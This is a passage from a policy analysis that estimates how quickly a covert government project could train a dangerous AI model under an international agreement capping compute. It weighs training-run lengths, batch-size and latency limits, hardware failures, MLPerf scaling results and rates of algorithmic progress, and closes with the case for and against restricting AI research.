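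The assumption that the algorithms stay fixed seems reasonable. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic has said that developers want to be sure of their algorithms before committing to a long pretraining run.

Epoch AI expects the trend in run length to reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If the limit were 6.6 months, the trend would already have reached it in the summer of 2026, within the same interval. Developers that reach the limit could keep making their runs larger by building clusters faster or by spreading one run over several clusters.

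Traced back from May 2027, the trend implies that a typical frontier run reached 146 days around August or September 2025. The reference run is therefore about as long as the trend implies for a frontier model of that time. By November 2026 the trend implies runs of more than seven months, but so few run lengths have been published that nobody outside the companies can easily check this.

### Whether developers plan this way

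In 2023 a student mentored by Epoch researchers tested the 2022 model against 95 past runs of known length and found that it described developers' behavior poorly. Developers trying to get the most computation for their money would have used recent chips. On average, the developers in the data used chips about two and a half years old, so they got about half the computation per dollar that they could have. Longer runs also got much more computation per dollar than shorter ones, so many developers could have done better by training for longer. Restricting the data to longer or larger runs changed these results little.

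Some of the assumptions look wrong as well. New chips arrive every year or two, not continuously, so a developer that waits a month usually gets nothing better. Chips also keep their value after a run, because the owner can use them for the next model or rent them out. The 2022 model counts their full price as a cost of a single run, which exaggerates the cost of buying many chips for a short run. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, said they did not plan their runs around future hardware.

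The longest training run in the data lasted six months, which exceeded only the strictest version of the upper limit, 5.4 months. The test gave over 95% confidence that the model did not describe past decisions, but the upper limits were still considered plausible.

In its reply, Epoch accepted part of the criticism, agreeing that developers mostly weigh how much a model is still improving against the attention and market share they lose by releasing it late. But it still expected a limit of about a year to hold roughly, as long as hardware and algorithms kept improving at recent rates. Sevilla and colleagues had also argued in 2022 that the optimum matters even if nobody plans around it, because developers that stray far from it fall behind the others.

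This defence is weaker than it sounds, because missing the optimum costs little. Relative to the best possible result, a run of length $L$ gets

$$gL\,e^{\,1-gL}$$

With Epoch AI's growth rates, a 146-day run gets 87% of the maximum, and a run half as long as the 8.6-month optimum still gets 82%. A developer that stopped this early would lose little ground to competitors, and releasing several months sooner could easily be worth more than the loss. The 8.6 months are best read as the length beyond which a company has little reason to train, and the model gives no strong reason to expect runs to come close to it.

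### A chosen length is not a minimum

Whichever side is right about companies, both explain run length by commercial motives. A commercial developer trains for months because that is a cheap way to get a lot of computation, and stops when releasing the model is worth more than improving it further. A covert developer wants a dangerous model before anyone finds the project, and would pay more per operation to finish sooner. Neither the observed run lengths nor Epoch AI's limit therefore sets a minimum for a covert project's training time.

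If efficiency stayed the same, such a project would need about 487,000 H100e instead of 100,000 to complete the reference run in 30 days. At the price MIRI's team uses, about $31,000 per H100e, the chips would cost about $15 billion instead of $3 billion. A company would probably see the extra spending as a waste, but a government that expected a decisive advantage might not. Physical limits might also prevent so many chips from working efficiently on one run.

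Hiding the chips may be harder than paying for them. If a search missed 1.5% of existing chips, as in Plan A, a country would need about 32 million H100e to keep 487,000 hidden. This difficulty is a better reason to expect a covert run to take months than anything in the record of commercial training runs.

But a government could also divert chips from declared data centres, and then it wouldn't have to hide them for long. It would be in a similar position to a company that rents chips. Sevilla and colleagues point out that their model does not apply to renters, who have a strong incentive to wait as long as possible and then train very briefly on many more chips. A government that diverts chips it already owns likewise gives up only a month or so of their normal use. The record of commercial training runs is especially misleading for this kind of violation, because it comes largely from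 developers that had to assemble clusters for training.

A project with only 20,000 H100e would need two years for the reference run, longer than any run a company would choose. The reasoning behind $1/g$ applies again here, because a project that can't get more chips can still wait for better algorithms. If published research kept improving them by 3x a year, the project would finish soonest by leaving its chips idle for about nine months and then training for eleven, for a total of under 20 months. Inspectors would have much less to find during the wait, because an idle cluster uses little power and runs no forbidden job.

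## How far extra chips can shorten a run

The obvious way for a government to train faster than companies do is to add chips. This works well up to a point, but some steps in training have to happen one after another, and extra chips do little to speed those up.

### Time on paper and the size of a hidden stockpile

In theory, the length of a run is its total FLOP divided by the speed the cluster actually reaches. The reference run's $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP match Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, the largest it had published for any model by September 2025. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts the previous largest, Grok 3, at about $4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP.

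Under the reference run's assumptions, one H100e gets through about $3.4 \times 10^{19}$ operations a day. The reference run therefore takes 14.6 million H100e-days, however the project divides them between chips and days:

| Chips (H100e) | Training time on paper |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 years |
| 50,000 | 293 days |
| 100,000 | 146 days |
| 500,000 | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 15 days |
| 27,000,000 | 13 hours |

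The last row uses Berg and Ho's estimate of what an American national project could gather by about the end of 2027. Nobody could hide a stockpile of that size, but a government that openly abandoned an agreement might come closer to it.

If training time is inversely proportional to the number of chips, a cap on hidden chips also sets a minimum training time. To make the reference run take at least a year, an agreement has to keep every hidden stockpile below 40,000 H100e. For 90 days, the cap is about 163,000. Seizing a given number of chips delays the run more when the stockpile is smaller. Seizing 50,000 of 500,000 hidden H100e adds three days to the run, while seizing 50,000 of 100,000 adds 146 days.

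Such a cap has to count computing power rather than chips, because newer chips are much faster. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 chip sustained 1,648 trillion operations per second while training DeepSeek-V3, compared with the 396 trillion per H100e assumed in the reference run. At NVIDIA's figure, 100,000 GB300s would finish the reference run in 35 days. Converting chips into H100e may still miss part of this gain if the conversion uses only 16-bit speeds, since NVIDIA's engineers did much of the work in a faster 8-bit format. The same page lists 1,298 trillion operations per second for the chip three months earlier, so better software alone had made it about 1.3 times as fast. Software improvements could also speed up a hidden stockpile without any added chips.

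These are a vendor's numbers from a benchmark its engineers had tuned carefully, and full training runs have had lower utilisation. Chip-hours imply an average of about 35% for Llama 3.1 405B and about 30% for DeepSeek-V3. At 30%, the reference run would take 195 days on 100,000 H100e.

### Critical batch size

Each step of a run starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so extra chips can process more data within a step, but they can't begin step 1,000 before step 999 has finished. To keep more chips busy, a developer usually makes the batch larger and hopes to need fewer steps.

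McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out when larger batches shorten training. Each batch gives a noisy estimate of how best to change the weights, and averaging over more examples reduces the noise. While the batch is small, doubling it nearly halves the number of steps needed. Once the estimate is accurate, adding examples to the batch hardly improves it, and most of the added computation is wasted.

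Let $S$ be the number of steps needed to reach some level of performance and $E$ the number of examples processed on the way. $S_{\min}$ and $E_{\min}$ are the lowest possible values of each. McCandlish and colleagues derived the relation

$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}} - 1\right)\left(\frac{E}{E_{\min}} - 1\right) = 1$$

and defined the critical batch size as $B_{\text{crit}} = E_{\min}/S_{\min}$. Since $E$ is the batch size $B$ times the number of steps, this becomes

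$$S = S_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B}\right), \qquad E = E_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B}{B_{\text{crit}}}\right)$$

Suppose a developer starts with a batch one tenth of the critical size. It needs $11\,S_{\min}$ steps and $1.1\,E_{\min}$ examples, and indeed $(11-1)(1.1-1) = 1$. Now let it multiply both the batch and the chips by ten, and then by ten again. Each chip does the same work per step as before, so a step takes the same time:

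| Batch size | Chips | Steps | Examples, and so computation | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1\,B_{\text{crit}}$ | 1x | $11\,S_{\min}$ | $1.1\,E_{\min}$ | 100% |
| $B_{\text{crit}}$ | 10x | $2\,S_{\min}$ | $2\,E_{\min}$ | 18% |
| $10\,B_{\text{crit}}$ | 100x | $1.1\,S_{\min}$ | $11\,E_{\min}$ | 10% |

The first tenfold increase in chips makes the run 5.5 times as fast. A second tenfold increase speeds it up by only a further factor of 1.8 and multiplies the computation used by 5.5. A company would rarely pay for that, but a government with spare chips might.

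McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on eight tasks, ranging from recognising handwritten digits to playing the computer game Dota 2. The theory predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. They also found that the noise grows as a model improves, so a run can use larger batches later. This suits a project that starts training while it is still installing chips, because it would have the fewest chips early in the run, when extra ones help least.

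### Newer estimates of the useful batch

The 2018 experiments came before today's large language models, and later work has moved the limit upwards. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, fitted their formulas to hundreds of language model runs. They found that the critical batch size grows with the amount of training data and does not depend on the size of the model. They also cite an earlier fit by Zhang and colleagues, who put the critical size at the point where a run needs 20% more data than the minimum:

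$$B_{\text{crit}} = 22.91 \times D^{0.47}$$

Here $D$ is the amount of training data, and both quantities are in tokens. We assume the reference run trains a model that uses all its weights for every token, with 20 tokens of training data per weight, a common rule for using computation efficiently. Then $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP correspond to about 2 trillion weights and 41 trillion tokens, and the formula gives a critical batch of about 57 million tokens.

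If the reference run on 100,000 H100e used batches of 4 million tokens, it would take about 10 million steps of 1.2 seconds each. With batches of 57 million tokens, 1.4 million H100e could complete each step in the same time and finish the run in about 12 days, including the extra 20% of data. However, 57 million tokens is a rough estimate, because Zhang and colleagues fitted the formula on a model with 302 million weights, several thousand times smaller than the reference run's.

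*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The NVIDIA team compared optimizers, the rules that turn each batch's estimate into a change in the weights. Results with AdamW, the usual choice, got worse at very large batches, while two newer optimizers, Muon and SOAP, stayed stable and efficient with batches of up to 100 million tokens. *Muon* (2025) had already reported that Muon needs 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW and that this advantage persists or grows as batches get larger.

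The result may not fully apply to a frontier run. Khona and colleagues used between 1 and 3 trillion tokens, compared with 41 trillion in the example above. Their largest model had 72 billion weights and sent each token to only 6 of 512 groups of weights, called experts. With a batch of 100 million tokens, the average expert processes about 1.2 million, so most of the weights are trained on much smaller batches, and only the shared weights are trained on the full batch.

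A project could predict its best batch size instead of finding it by trial and error at full scale. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) proposes a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, the number of steps and the batch size. Fitting this formula takes far fewer runs than fitting earlier ones, because runs with a badly chosen batch size are useful too.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that the number of training steps may limit pretraining, and that data only appears to be the limit because each step normally uses new data. If that is right, the number of steps is hard to reduce, and a developer who wants a much better model quickly will have to make each step faster.

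### Delays between chips

Extra chips make each training step faster because each chip does a smaller share of the work. The chips finish their calculations sooner but still have to exchange the results, so the exchange takes up a growing part of the step. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated how large a run can get before these exchanges become a serious problem.

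A simulation modelled three-month training runs on H100s in servers of eight, with a slower network between the servers. Chips can divide the work by processing different data, or by splitting up the model's layers, the calculations within a layer or the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. The simulation searched for the fastest combination of these methods. Utilisation fell below 80% of what a single chip can sustain at about $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, or $7 \times 10^{28}$ for mixture-of-experts models. Above about $2 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP, no number of chips could finish the run in three months.

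That last limit comes from latency, the minimum delay of each operation. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 100 blocks of layers, each with four operations per step that must run in sequence. They allow 9 microseconds for each operation, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. They also assume batches of 4 million tokens, so the reference run would need 10 million steps and take at least 10 hours.

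The limits for three months say little directly about a smaller run that has to finish sooner, but their formulas can be turned around. The largest possible run grows with the square of the time available, so the shortest time for a given run shrinks with the square root of its size. For the point where utilisation starts to fall, this gives

$$91 \text{ days} \times \sqrt{\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{2 \times 10^{28}}} \approx 14 \text{ days}$$

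The same conversion for their other limits gives:

| Limit | Largest three-month run (FLOP) | Shortest time for the reference run | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation falls, ordinary network | $2 \times 10^{28}$ | 14 days | 1 million |
| Utilisation falls, fast links between all chips | $4 \times 10^{29}$ | 3 days | 4.5 million |
| Latency starts to reduce utilisation | $3 \times 10^{30}$ | 1.2 days | 12 million |
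| Latency makes the run impossible | $2 \times 10^{31}$ | 10–11 hours | No number is enough to go faster |

Adding chips beyond the first limit still shortens a run, but by less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to fall with roughly the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so eight times the chips would make a run four to five times as fast. They warn that their formulas are accurate only to within an order of magnitude or two. If the first limit is off by a factor of ten, the 14-day figure could be anywhere between about 5 and 46 days.

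The batch size matters most. Under their formulas, a run can finish in half the time if it can use batches twice as large. They assumed 4 million tokens partly because it was unclear whether optimizers that use more information about how the weights interact would ever be practical at the frontier. Muon and SOAP are roughly this kind of optimizer, so Khona and colleagues' results remove some of that doubt. NVIDIA's newer systems also connect 72 chips with the fast links that used to connect eight. Both changes suggest that the physical limit is shorter than 14 days. But finishing in under 14 days takes more than a million H100e, so a covert project would probably run out of chips before delays between them became the main obstacle. These figures assume a single site, and spreading the run over several would add longer delays.

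### Hardware failures

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that chips never fail and describe failures in clusters of a million chips as difficult but "likely manageable". This may be too optimistic for a project that needs to finish quickly.

Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of pretraining Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s, or one about every three hours. It traced most of them to hardware. The run still spent over 90% of the time on useful training. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would stop about every half hour, and a cluster of a million about every three minutes.

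The reference run takes 14.6 million chip-days on H100s whatever the size of the cluster, so at Meta's rate it would be interrupted about 6,900 times. If each interruption sets the whole cluster back five minutes, including the work lost since the last checkpoint, the total delay would be 24 days, however many chips are used. That is tolerable in a run of 146 days, but it would more than double a run of 15 days.

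A project could reduce the time lost to interruptions in other ways. If it recovered from each one in a minute, it would lose only five days. It could also keep spare chips and design the run so that a failure stops one group of chips while the others continue. Faster chips would help too, because fewer of them can do the same work. With GB300s at NVIDIA's benchmark speed, the run would take 3.5 million chip-days, and it would lose about six days to five-minute stops if GB300s fail no more often than H100s. Meituan's short downtime suggests that developers have become better at handling failures, though a covert project might not match it.

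### What MLPerf shows about scaling

Theory is only part of the evidence, since companies regularly time how fast they can train the same model on clusters of different sizes. They do this in MLPerf Training, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, in which each entrant trains a model until it reaches a fixed quality target. MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026) collects the entrants' own statements. The cloud company CoreWeave entered DeepSeek-V3 on three sizes of cluster:

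| GB300 chips | Minutes to the target | Gain from doubling the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5.54 | |
| 4,096 | 3.09 | 1.79x |
| 8,192 | 2.02 | 1.53x |

Four times the chips made CoreWeave's training 2.7 times as fast, so its description of this scaling as "near-linear" is generous. The second doubling gained clearly less than the first. Cisco reports 76–80% efficiency from doubling the chips on smaller systems, similar to CoreWeave's second doubling.

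Results for Llama 3.1 405B are harder to compare because the runs used different types of chip as well as different numbers of them. CoreWeave reached the target in 9.77 minutes on 4,096 GB300s. Microsoft Azure took 7.07 minutes on 8,192 of the slower GB200s, according to NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*. Records from successive years also differ in more than chip count. In the previous round, an entry on more than 5,000 chips was 2.7 times as fast as the best earlier result on chips of the same generation. NVIDIA attributes this partly to using more than twice as many chips and partly to a 4-bit number format, which its chips process at least twice as fast as an 8-bit one.

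The benchmark ends long before a model is finished. At NVIDIA's figure of 1,648 trillion operations per second per chip, 8,192 GB300s perform about $1.6 \times 10^{21}$ operations in 2.02 minutes, about a two-thousandth of the operations DeepSeek used to train the model. At that speed, the same chips would need 2.6 days for the full training and about a month for Llama 3.1 405B. NVIDIA's marketing claim that such clusters can compress "multi-month training cycles into a matter of minutes or hours" does not hold for either model.

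A test this short also provides almost no evidence about failures, because at the rate Meta reported, 8,192 chips would have about a 2% chance of an interruption in seven minutes. And the benchmark covers only one stage of training, on a well-known model that the engineers have already tuned the software for.

In other respects, a short test may make scaling look worse than it would be in a full run. Training usually begins with a warm-up, in which the changes to the weights start small and gradually get larger. This takes up a much larger share of a short test than of a run lasting months. The computer manufacturer HPE trained Llama 3.1 405B to the benchmark target on a single rack in 475 minutes. It cut this to 158 minutes by shortening the warm-up, and to 50 by also using smaller batches. The larger batches had therefore been wasting most of the computation in the test, much as McCandlish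 and colleagues would predict. The waste could be smaller in a full run, where larger batches remain useful.

Hardware seems to scale very well when the work per chip stays the same. Feedbagel's *Azure achieves record MLPerf training time for Llama 405B using 8,192-GPU cluster*, an aggregator's summary of Microsoft's account, reports an efficiency of 99.8%, with step times of about 1.27 seconds that hardly changed as the cluster grew. A project would need this kind of scaling to turn extra chips into larger batches, but the summary is weak evidence and the test covered only thousands of chips.

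### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

Pretraining data exists before the run starts, so how fast a cluster can read it depends only on the cluster. In reinforcement learning, however, the model has to produce its own data by attempting tasks, and the training program can't score an attempt until it ends. More chips let the model make more attempts at once, but each attempt still takes time because the model writes its output one token at a time and then waits for programs or tests to run.

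If training takes $U$ rounds of attempts, each round starts from the weights that the previous one produced, and an attempt lasts $\tau$, then

$$T_{\text{RL}} \ge U \times \tau$$

A run of 1,000 rounds takes at least 7 days if each attempt lasts 10 minutes, at least 42 days if each lasts an hour, and at least 333 days if each lasts 8 hours. These figures are only illustrations, because developers rarely publish how many rounds their largest runs take or how long the attempts last.

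More attempts per round can reduce the number of rounds. McCandlish and colleagues expected the noise to be larger in complex reinforcement learning, because the same action can lead to different results and the program has to work out which of many actions earned the score. With more noise, batches can grow larger before extra attempts stop helping much. Their Dota 2 agent learned from batches of over a million time steps. But a run still needs at least $S_{\min}$ training steps, and each one has to wait for its attempts to finish.

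A developer can finish sooner than this bound implies by starting new attempts while old ones are still running and learning from each as it finishes, instead of waiting for the slowest. Overlapping four rounds cuts the 42 days to about 11. However, some of the attempts then come from outdated weights, which makes them less reliable to learn from. A project could also train mainly on short tasks and hope that the skills carry over to long ones.

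How much time reinforcement learning adds depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the danger comes from knowledge the model picks up in pretraining, reinforcement learning may add only a few days. If it comes from the ability to carry out long projects without help, the model may need practice on tasks that take hours. The known runs don't settle this. Olmo 3's extra reinforcement learning took weeks, but it used so few chips that a larger cluster might have shortened it considerably.

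### The shortest run the evidence supports

The shortest training time that the evidence reasonably supports for the reference run is about a month (29 days by calculation), on around 500,000 H100e. Keeping that many chips busy would take batches of about 20 million tokens, well within the range that Khona and colleagues tested. The cluster would be half the size at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect delays between chips to matter. About 120,000 GB300s could finish the run in the same time if they sustained NVIDIA's benchmark speed.

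A two-month run is also quite possible. If H100s failed at Meta's rate and each failure stopped the run for five minutes, it would take 53 days instead of 29. If each doubling from 100,000 H100e upwards made training only 1.53x faster, as CoreWeave's second doubling did in the benchmark, the run would take 54 days on 500,000. The runs with known lengths used tens of thousands of chips at most, so any figure for half a million is an extrapolation.

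A run as short as two weeks seems possible for a party that has a million H100e and has largely solved the problem of failures. A run of a few days would require several million chips, and probably a government that was no longer trying to hide. Reinforcement learning on long tasks could add weeks to any of these figures, but a cautious planner shouldn't rely on that, since nobody knows whether a dangerous model needs it.

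Large batches and delays between chips cause little trouble for a hidden stockpile of 100,000 H100e or fewer, and failures would make the run longer. So 146 days is a fair estimate of the minimum training time, as long as the run takes $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and the chips perform no better than the reference run assumes.

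## How better algorithms reduce the computation needed

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations, so a dangerous model that takes $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP today will probably take fewer next year. The run gets shorter even if the hidden chips stay the same. If the computation needed falls by a factor of $a$ each year, a run that starts $t$ years from now on 100,000 H100e takes

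$$T(t) = \frac{146 \text{ days}}{a^{t}}$$

If better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of 3 each year, the reference run would take 49 days if it started a year later. With a factor of 6, it would take 24 days. A run that has already started gains little, because developers usually settle on their methods beforehand. The yearly factor, $a$, is hard to estimate. Estimates for training range from about 3 to 60, partly because they measure different things.

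### How researchers measure the gains

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a performance target and track the least computation anyone has needed to reach it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) does this for AlexNet, an image recognition model from 2012. By 2019 developers could match AlexNet's performance with 44 times fewer operations, an improvement of about 1.7x a year. However, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) calculates that such an estimate can change about tenfold depending on how difficult the target is. Better algorithms seem to matter less when the target is easy, because early models can reach it just by using more computation.

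For language models, most later work starts from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). It uses a formula for how a model's prediction error $L$ falls with the number of weights $n$ and the amount of training data $d$:

$$L = L_0 + \frac{k_1}{n^{\alpha}} + \frac{k_2}{d^{\beta}}$$

The other symbols are constants. Better methods make a model perform as if it had more weights and more data, so the formula replaces $n$ with $n e^{r_n t}$ and $d$ with $d e^{r_d t}$. A developer who only wants to match the old error can then use fewer weights and less data. Since training takes about $6nd$ operations, the computation needed falls by a factor of $e^{r_n + r_d}$ each year. For the pretraining of models from 2012 to 2023, this factor was about 3x a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also relies on a 2024 study for its range of 2x to 6x.

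Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score $s$ and related it to training computation $C$:

$$s = k \ln C + b$$

Better methods raise $b$. An increase of $\Delta b$ divides the computation needed to reach a given score by $e^{\Delta b / k}$. Among the most capable models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, and $k$ averaged 0.168 across three generations of Meta's Llama models, so the computation needed fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$ each year.

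This estimate depends heavily on $k$, which comes from only 12 models. The first two Llama generations imply 4x to 5x a year, and the third implies 20x. The full range is 1x to 50x. Tracking the models with the best algorithms, instead of the most capable ones, gives about 9x.

### Catching up with existing models

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which MIRI published in December 2025, gives much higher estimates. Aaron Scher, who helped draft MIRI's treaty, sorted models from 2023 to 2025 by capability. At each level, he drew a line through the models that had set a new record for low training computation. The median line fell by a factor of 16 a year, and an average weighted by his judgment of which levels were most informative fell by a factor of about 60.

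These lines range from 2x to 30,000x a year, and some are based on very few models. Scher himself expected 20x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who worked on the 6x estimate, argued that two unusually inefficient models had driven the result. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16x and the weighted average fell to 44x, so Shah withdrew that claim. His other objections still stand. Developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, and newer models often write out long reasoning before they answer, which moves computation from training to use. In Scher's example, a Qwen model beat another that was seven and a half months older and had taken about ten times as much computation to train, but the newer model cost more to run because it wrote many more tokens per answer.

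Scher and Shah ended up with fairly similar forecasts. For the year to September 2026, Scher forecast a 20-fold drop in the computation needed to match one DeepSeek model, and Shah forecast a drop of about 13-fold. Shah agreed that 3-fold was too low for this kind of progress.

Catching up is easier than going first, because a developer can use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities for about 3% of the training computation. But distillation needs a more capable model to learn from. If a dangerous model already exists and the covert project can get its outputs, the rates of 16x to 60x may apply. If the agreement came before anyone built a dangerous model, the project has to go beyond every existing model, and those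 rates are probably too high.

Two estimates from 2026 fall between these extremes. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models and found that methods shared across the field cut the computation needed for a given score by 7.5x between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5x a year. In the Epoch AI review, Anson Ho, who worked on both the 3x and the 6x estimates, guesses 10x for all of training but calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

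| Source | What it covers | Yearly reduction | Range | Reference run after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5–64x | 49 days |
| Mertens and colleagues | Methods shared across the field, 2022–2025 | About 3.5x | | 42 days |
| Ho and colleagues | The most capable models, mostly pretraining | 6x | 1–50x | 24 days |
| Epoch AI | All training, an informed guess | 10x | 2–50x | 15 days |
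| MIRI | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16–60x | 2–200x | 2–9 days |

### Gains that need large runs or better data

Some of the measured progress may not come from new methods. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the improvements behind an estimated 22,000x gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with individual improvements removed and measured how much more computation they needed. Most improvements reduced computation by less than 2x, and together they reduced it by less than 10x. Adding improvements that other researchers had measured still left the total below 100x.

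They then compared models of different sizes. Transformers, the design behind almost all current language models, were more efficient than the older LSTM design, and their advantage grew with the size of the run. Epoch AI puts this advantage at 6.3x for runs of $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26x at $3 \times 10^{16}$. When Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the size of 2023 models, 88% of the gains they could account for, on a logarithmic scale, came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between the number of weights and the amount of data.

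If this is right, much of the apparent progress came from using a few old ideas in ever larger runs, and progress would slow under an agreement that stopped runs from growing. An improvement of 100x over 11 years is only about 1.5x a year. After one year of progress at that rate, the reference run would still take 96 days.

The evidence for this is thin, because the experiments used at most about $10^{18}$ FLOP and the extrapolation covers another five orders of magnitude. The evidence also leaves out post-training and most of the gains from better data. Epoch AI points out that models had recently improved without much growth in training computation, which better data explains more easily. Developers have replaced raw web text with carefully filtered text, much of it written by other models, and they spend billions of dollars on data.

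*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that developers found methods that suit large runs because they were doing large runs. If computation became scarce, they might look for methods that make small runs more effective. An agreement that made computation scarce could therefore push legitimate researchers towards the methods that a small hidden cluster needs.

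### What this does to the reference run

Algorithmic progress of 3x to 10x a year seems a reasonable range for planning against a project that has to go beyond existing models. The lower figure fits the long-term record, and the upper one allows for progress in post-training, which most estimates leave out. The table also includes 1.5x, in case most past gains depended on training runs getting larger. Its last column shows when a training run at the limit in MIRI's draft treaty could produce a model that takes $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to train today.

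| Yearly reduction | Training time after 1 year | Training time after 2 years | Hidden H100e that would still need 146 days after 2 years | Years until $10^{24}$ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 97 days | 65 days | 44,000 | 15 |
| 3x | 49 days | 16 days | 11,000 | 5.7 |
| 6x | 24 days | 4 days | 2,800 | 3.5 |
| 10x | 15 days | 1.5 days | 1,000 | 2.7 |

Inspectors could offset better algorithms by finding more of the hidden chips. But if algorithms improve 3x a year, inspectors would need to cut the hidden stockpile to a third of its size every year just to keep the training time at 146 days.

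The warning window shrinks more slowly than the training time because it also includes assembly. If assembly takes 120 days, a year of algorithmic progress that cuts the computation needed by a factor of three shortens the window from 266 days to 169. If the project instead uses the gain to build a smaller cluster, the cluster may take less time to assemble and be harder to find.

These figures assume that the rate stays constant, that gains on benchmarks carry over to dangerous capabilities, and that the new methods run as well on the hidden chips as the old ones did. They also assume that the computation needed falls equally for every stage of training, though it might not for reinforcement learning on long tasks.

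The biggest assumption is that the covert project learns the new methods, and developers differ greatly in what they know. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the most efficient developer gets up to 61 times as much out of its computation as a typical small developer, though this advantage is mainly in smaller models. If a covert project's methods were a tenth as efficient as the reference run assumes, its run would take four years instead of 146 days. But a government that could order its leading AI company to help would start with some of the best methods.

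### Whether progress would continue under an agreement

A limit on training runs does not by itself stop research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that developers can use a better training algorithm in their next run. If legitimate researchers kept publishing, a covert project could use their methods without having to develop them. Methods that companies kept secret could still leak through spies or employees who changed jobs.

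Progress would probably slow, because researchers could no longer test their ideas in large runs. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Under a limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP, nobody could legally test a method at even a hundredth of the reference run's size. The covert project would have to rely on methods untested at large scale or use some of its own chips for experiments.

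But a lot of research needs very little computation. The largest experiments by Gundlach and colleagues were about 10,000 times smaller than the runs that would need approval under MIRI's draft.

Fewer researchers would also mean slower progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that AI systems become about 2.1 times as efficient each time the total research effort to date doubles. Efficiency has grown by about 2.5x a year while the number of staff at leading companies grew by about 2.4x a year. If staff numbers stopped growing and researchers didn't duplicate each other's work, this relation implies that efficiency would grow by about 1.9x in the first year and 1.5x in the second. These figures are only a rough guide to training, because Tadepalli mainly measures the computation needed to run models. They also assume that people do the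 research. If AI systems could do it, limiting staff would slow progress less.

### Restricting research

The research ban that Scher and colleagues propose covers work that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. The main argument for the ban is that the halt might have to last decades, and algorithms that improve 3x a year would close the gap between $10^{24}$ and $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in less than six years. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks governments would likely need some restrictions on research to hold back AI for more than a few months. Barnett, who also worked on the draft, adds that algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse. Once a method is published, nobody can take it back, whereas inspectors can still seize a hidden chip years later.

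A ban on this research would be much harder to enforce than one on chips. A research group doesn't need a 70-megawatt power supply, and its results may fit in a short document. The draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers. Barnett suggests keeping track of researchers and interviewing them regularly, but admits they could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. States may also refuse to open classified programmes to inspectors, in which case even a state that obeys the ban can't prove it. But few people can currently advance the frontier, so others might notice if a government recruited many of them for a secret project.

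It is also hard to say what the ban should cover. If much of the progress comes from better data, the ban would have to cover companies that filter text or write practice tasks for models. Many methods that would help a covert project also make permitted AI cheaper.

The objection that a research ban would limit freedom of inquiry is at least as serious. The ban would restrict which questions people may study and what they may tell each other, whereas limits on chips restrict what people may do with expensive machines. Scientists who had broken no law would have to report on their work, and others might avoid related subjects for fear of breaking the rules, including research on making AI less dangerous. Officials would decide which ideas were too dangerous to discuss, and critics would find it hard to challenge those decisions without seeing the ideas. Scher and colleagues accept that their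 agreement creates some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the risk is greater without it. They want to keep the restrictions narrow but expect they may have to widen them later.

The drawbacks of controlling research seem hard to justify in an agreement meant to last only a year or two, because the limit on large runs already blocks large experiments and inspectors can enforce it by watching chips. But limits on chips probably would not work for a halt of several decades without some control over research.

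Under AI 2040's *Plan A*, all AI research becomes public, so that governments can see what is happening and dozens of companies can catch up with the leaders. A covert project could read the same research, so the assumption that it learns the new methods would be almost automatically true. But inspectors would also know how much computation a dangerous model takes and could update their estimate of the warning time, whereas under a research ban they would have to guess what a secret programme had discovered.

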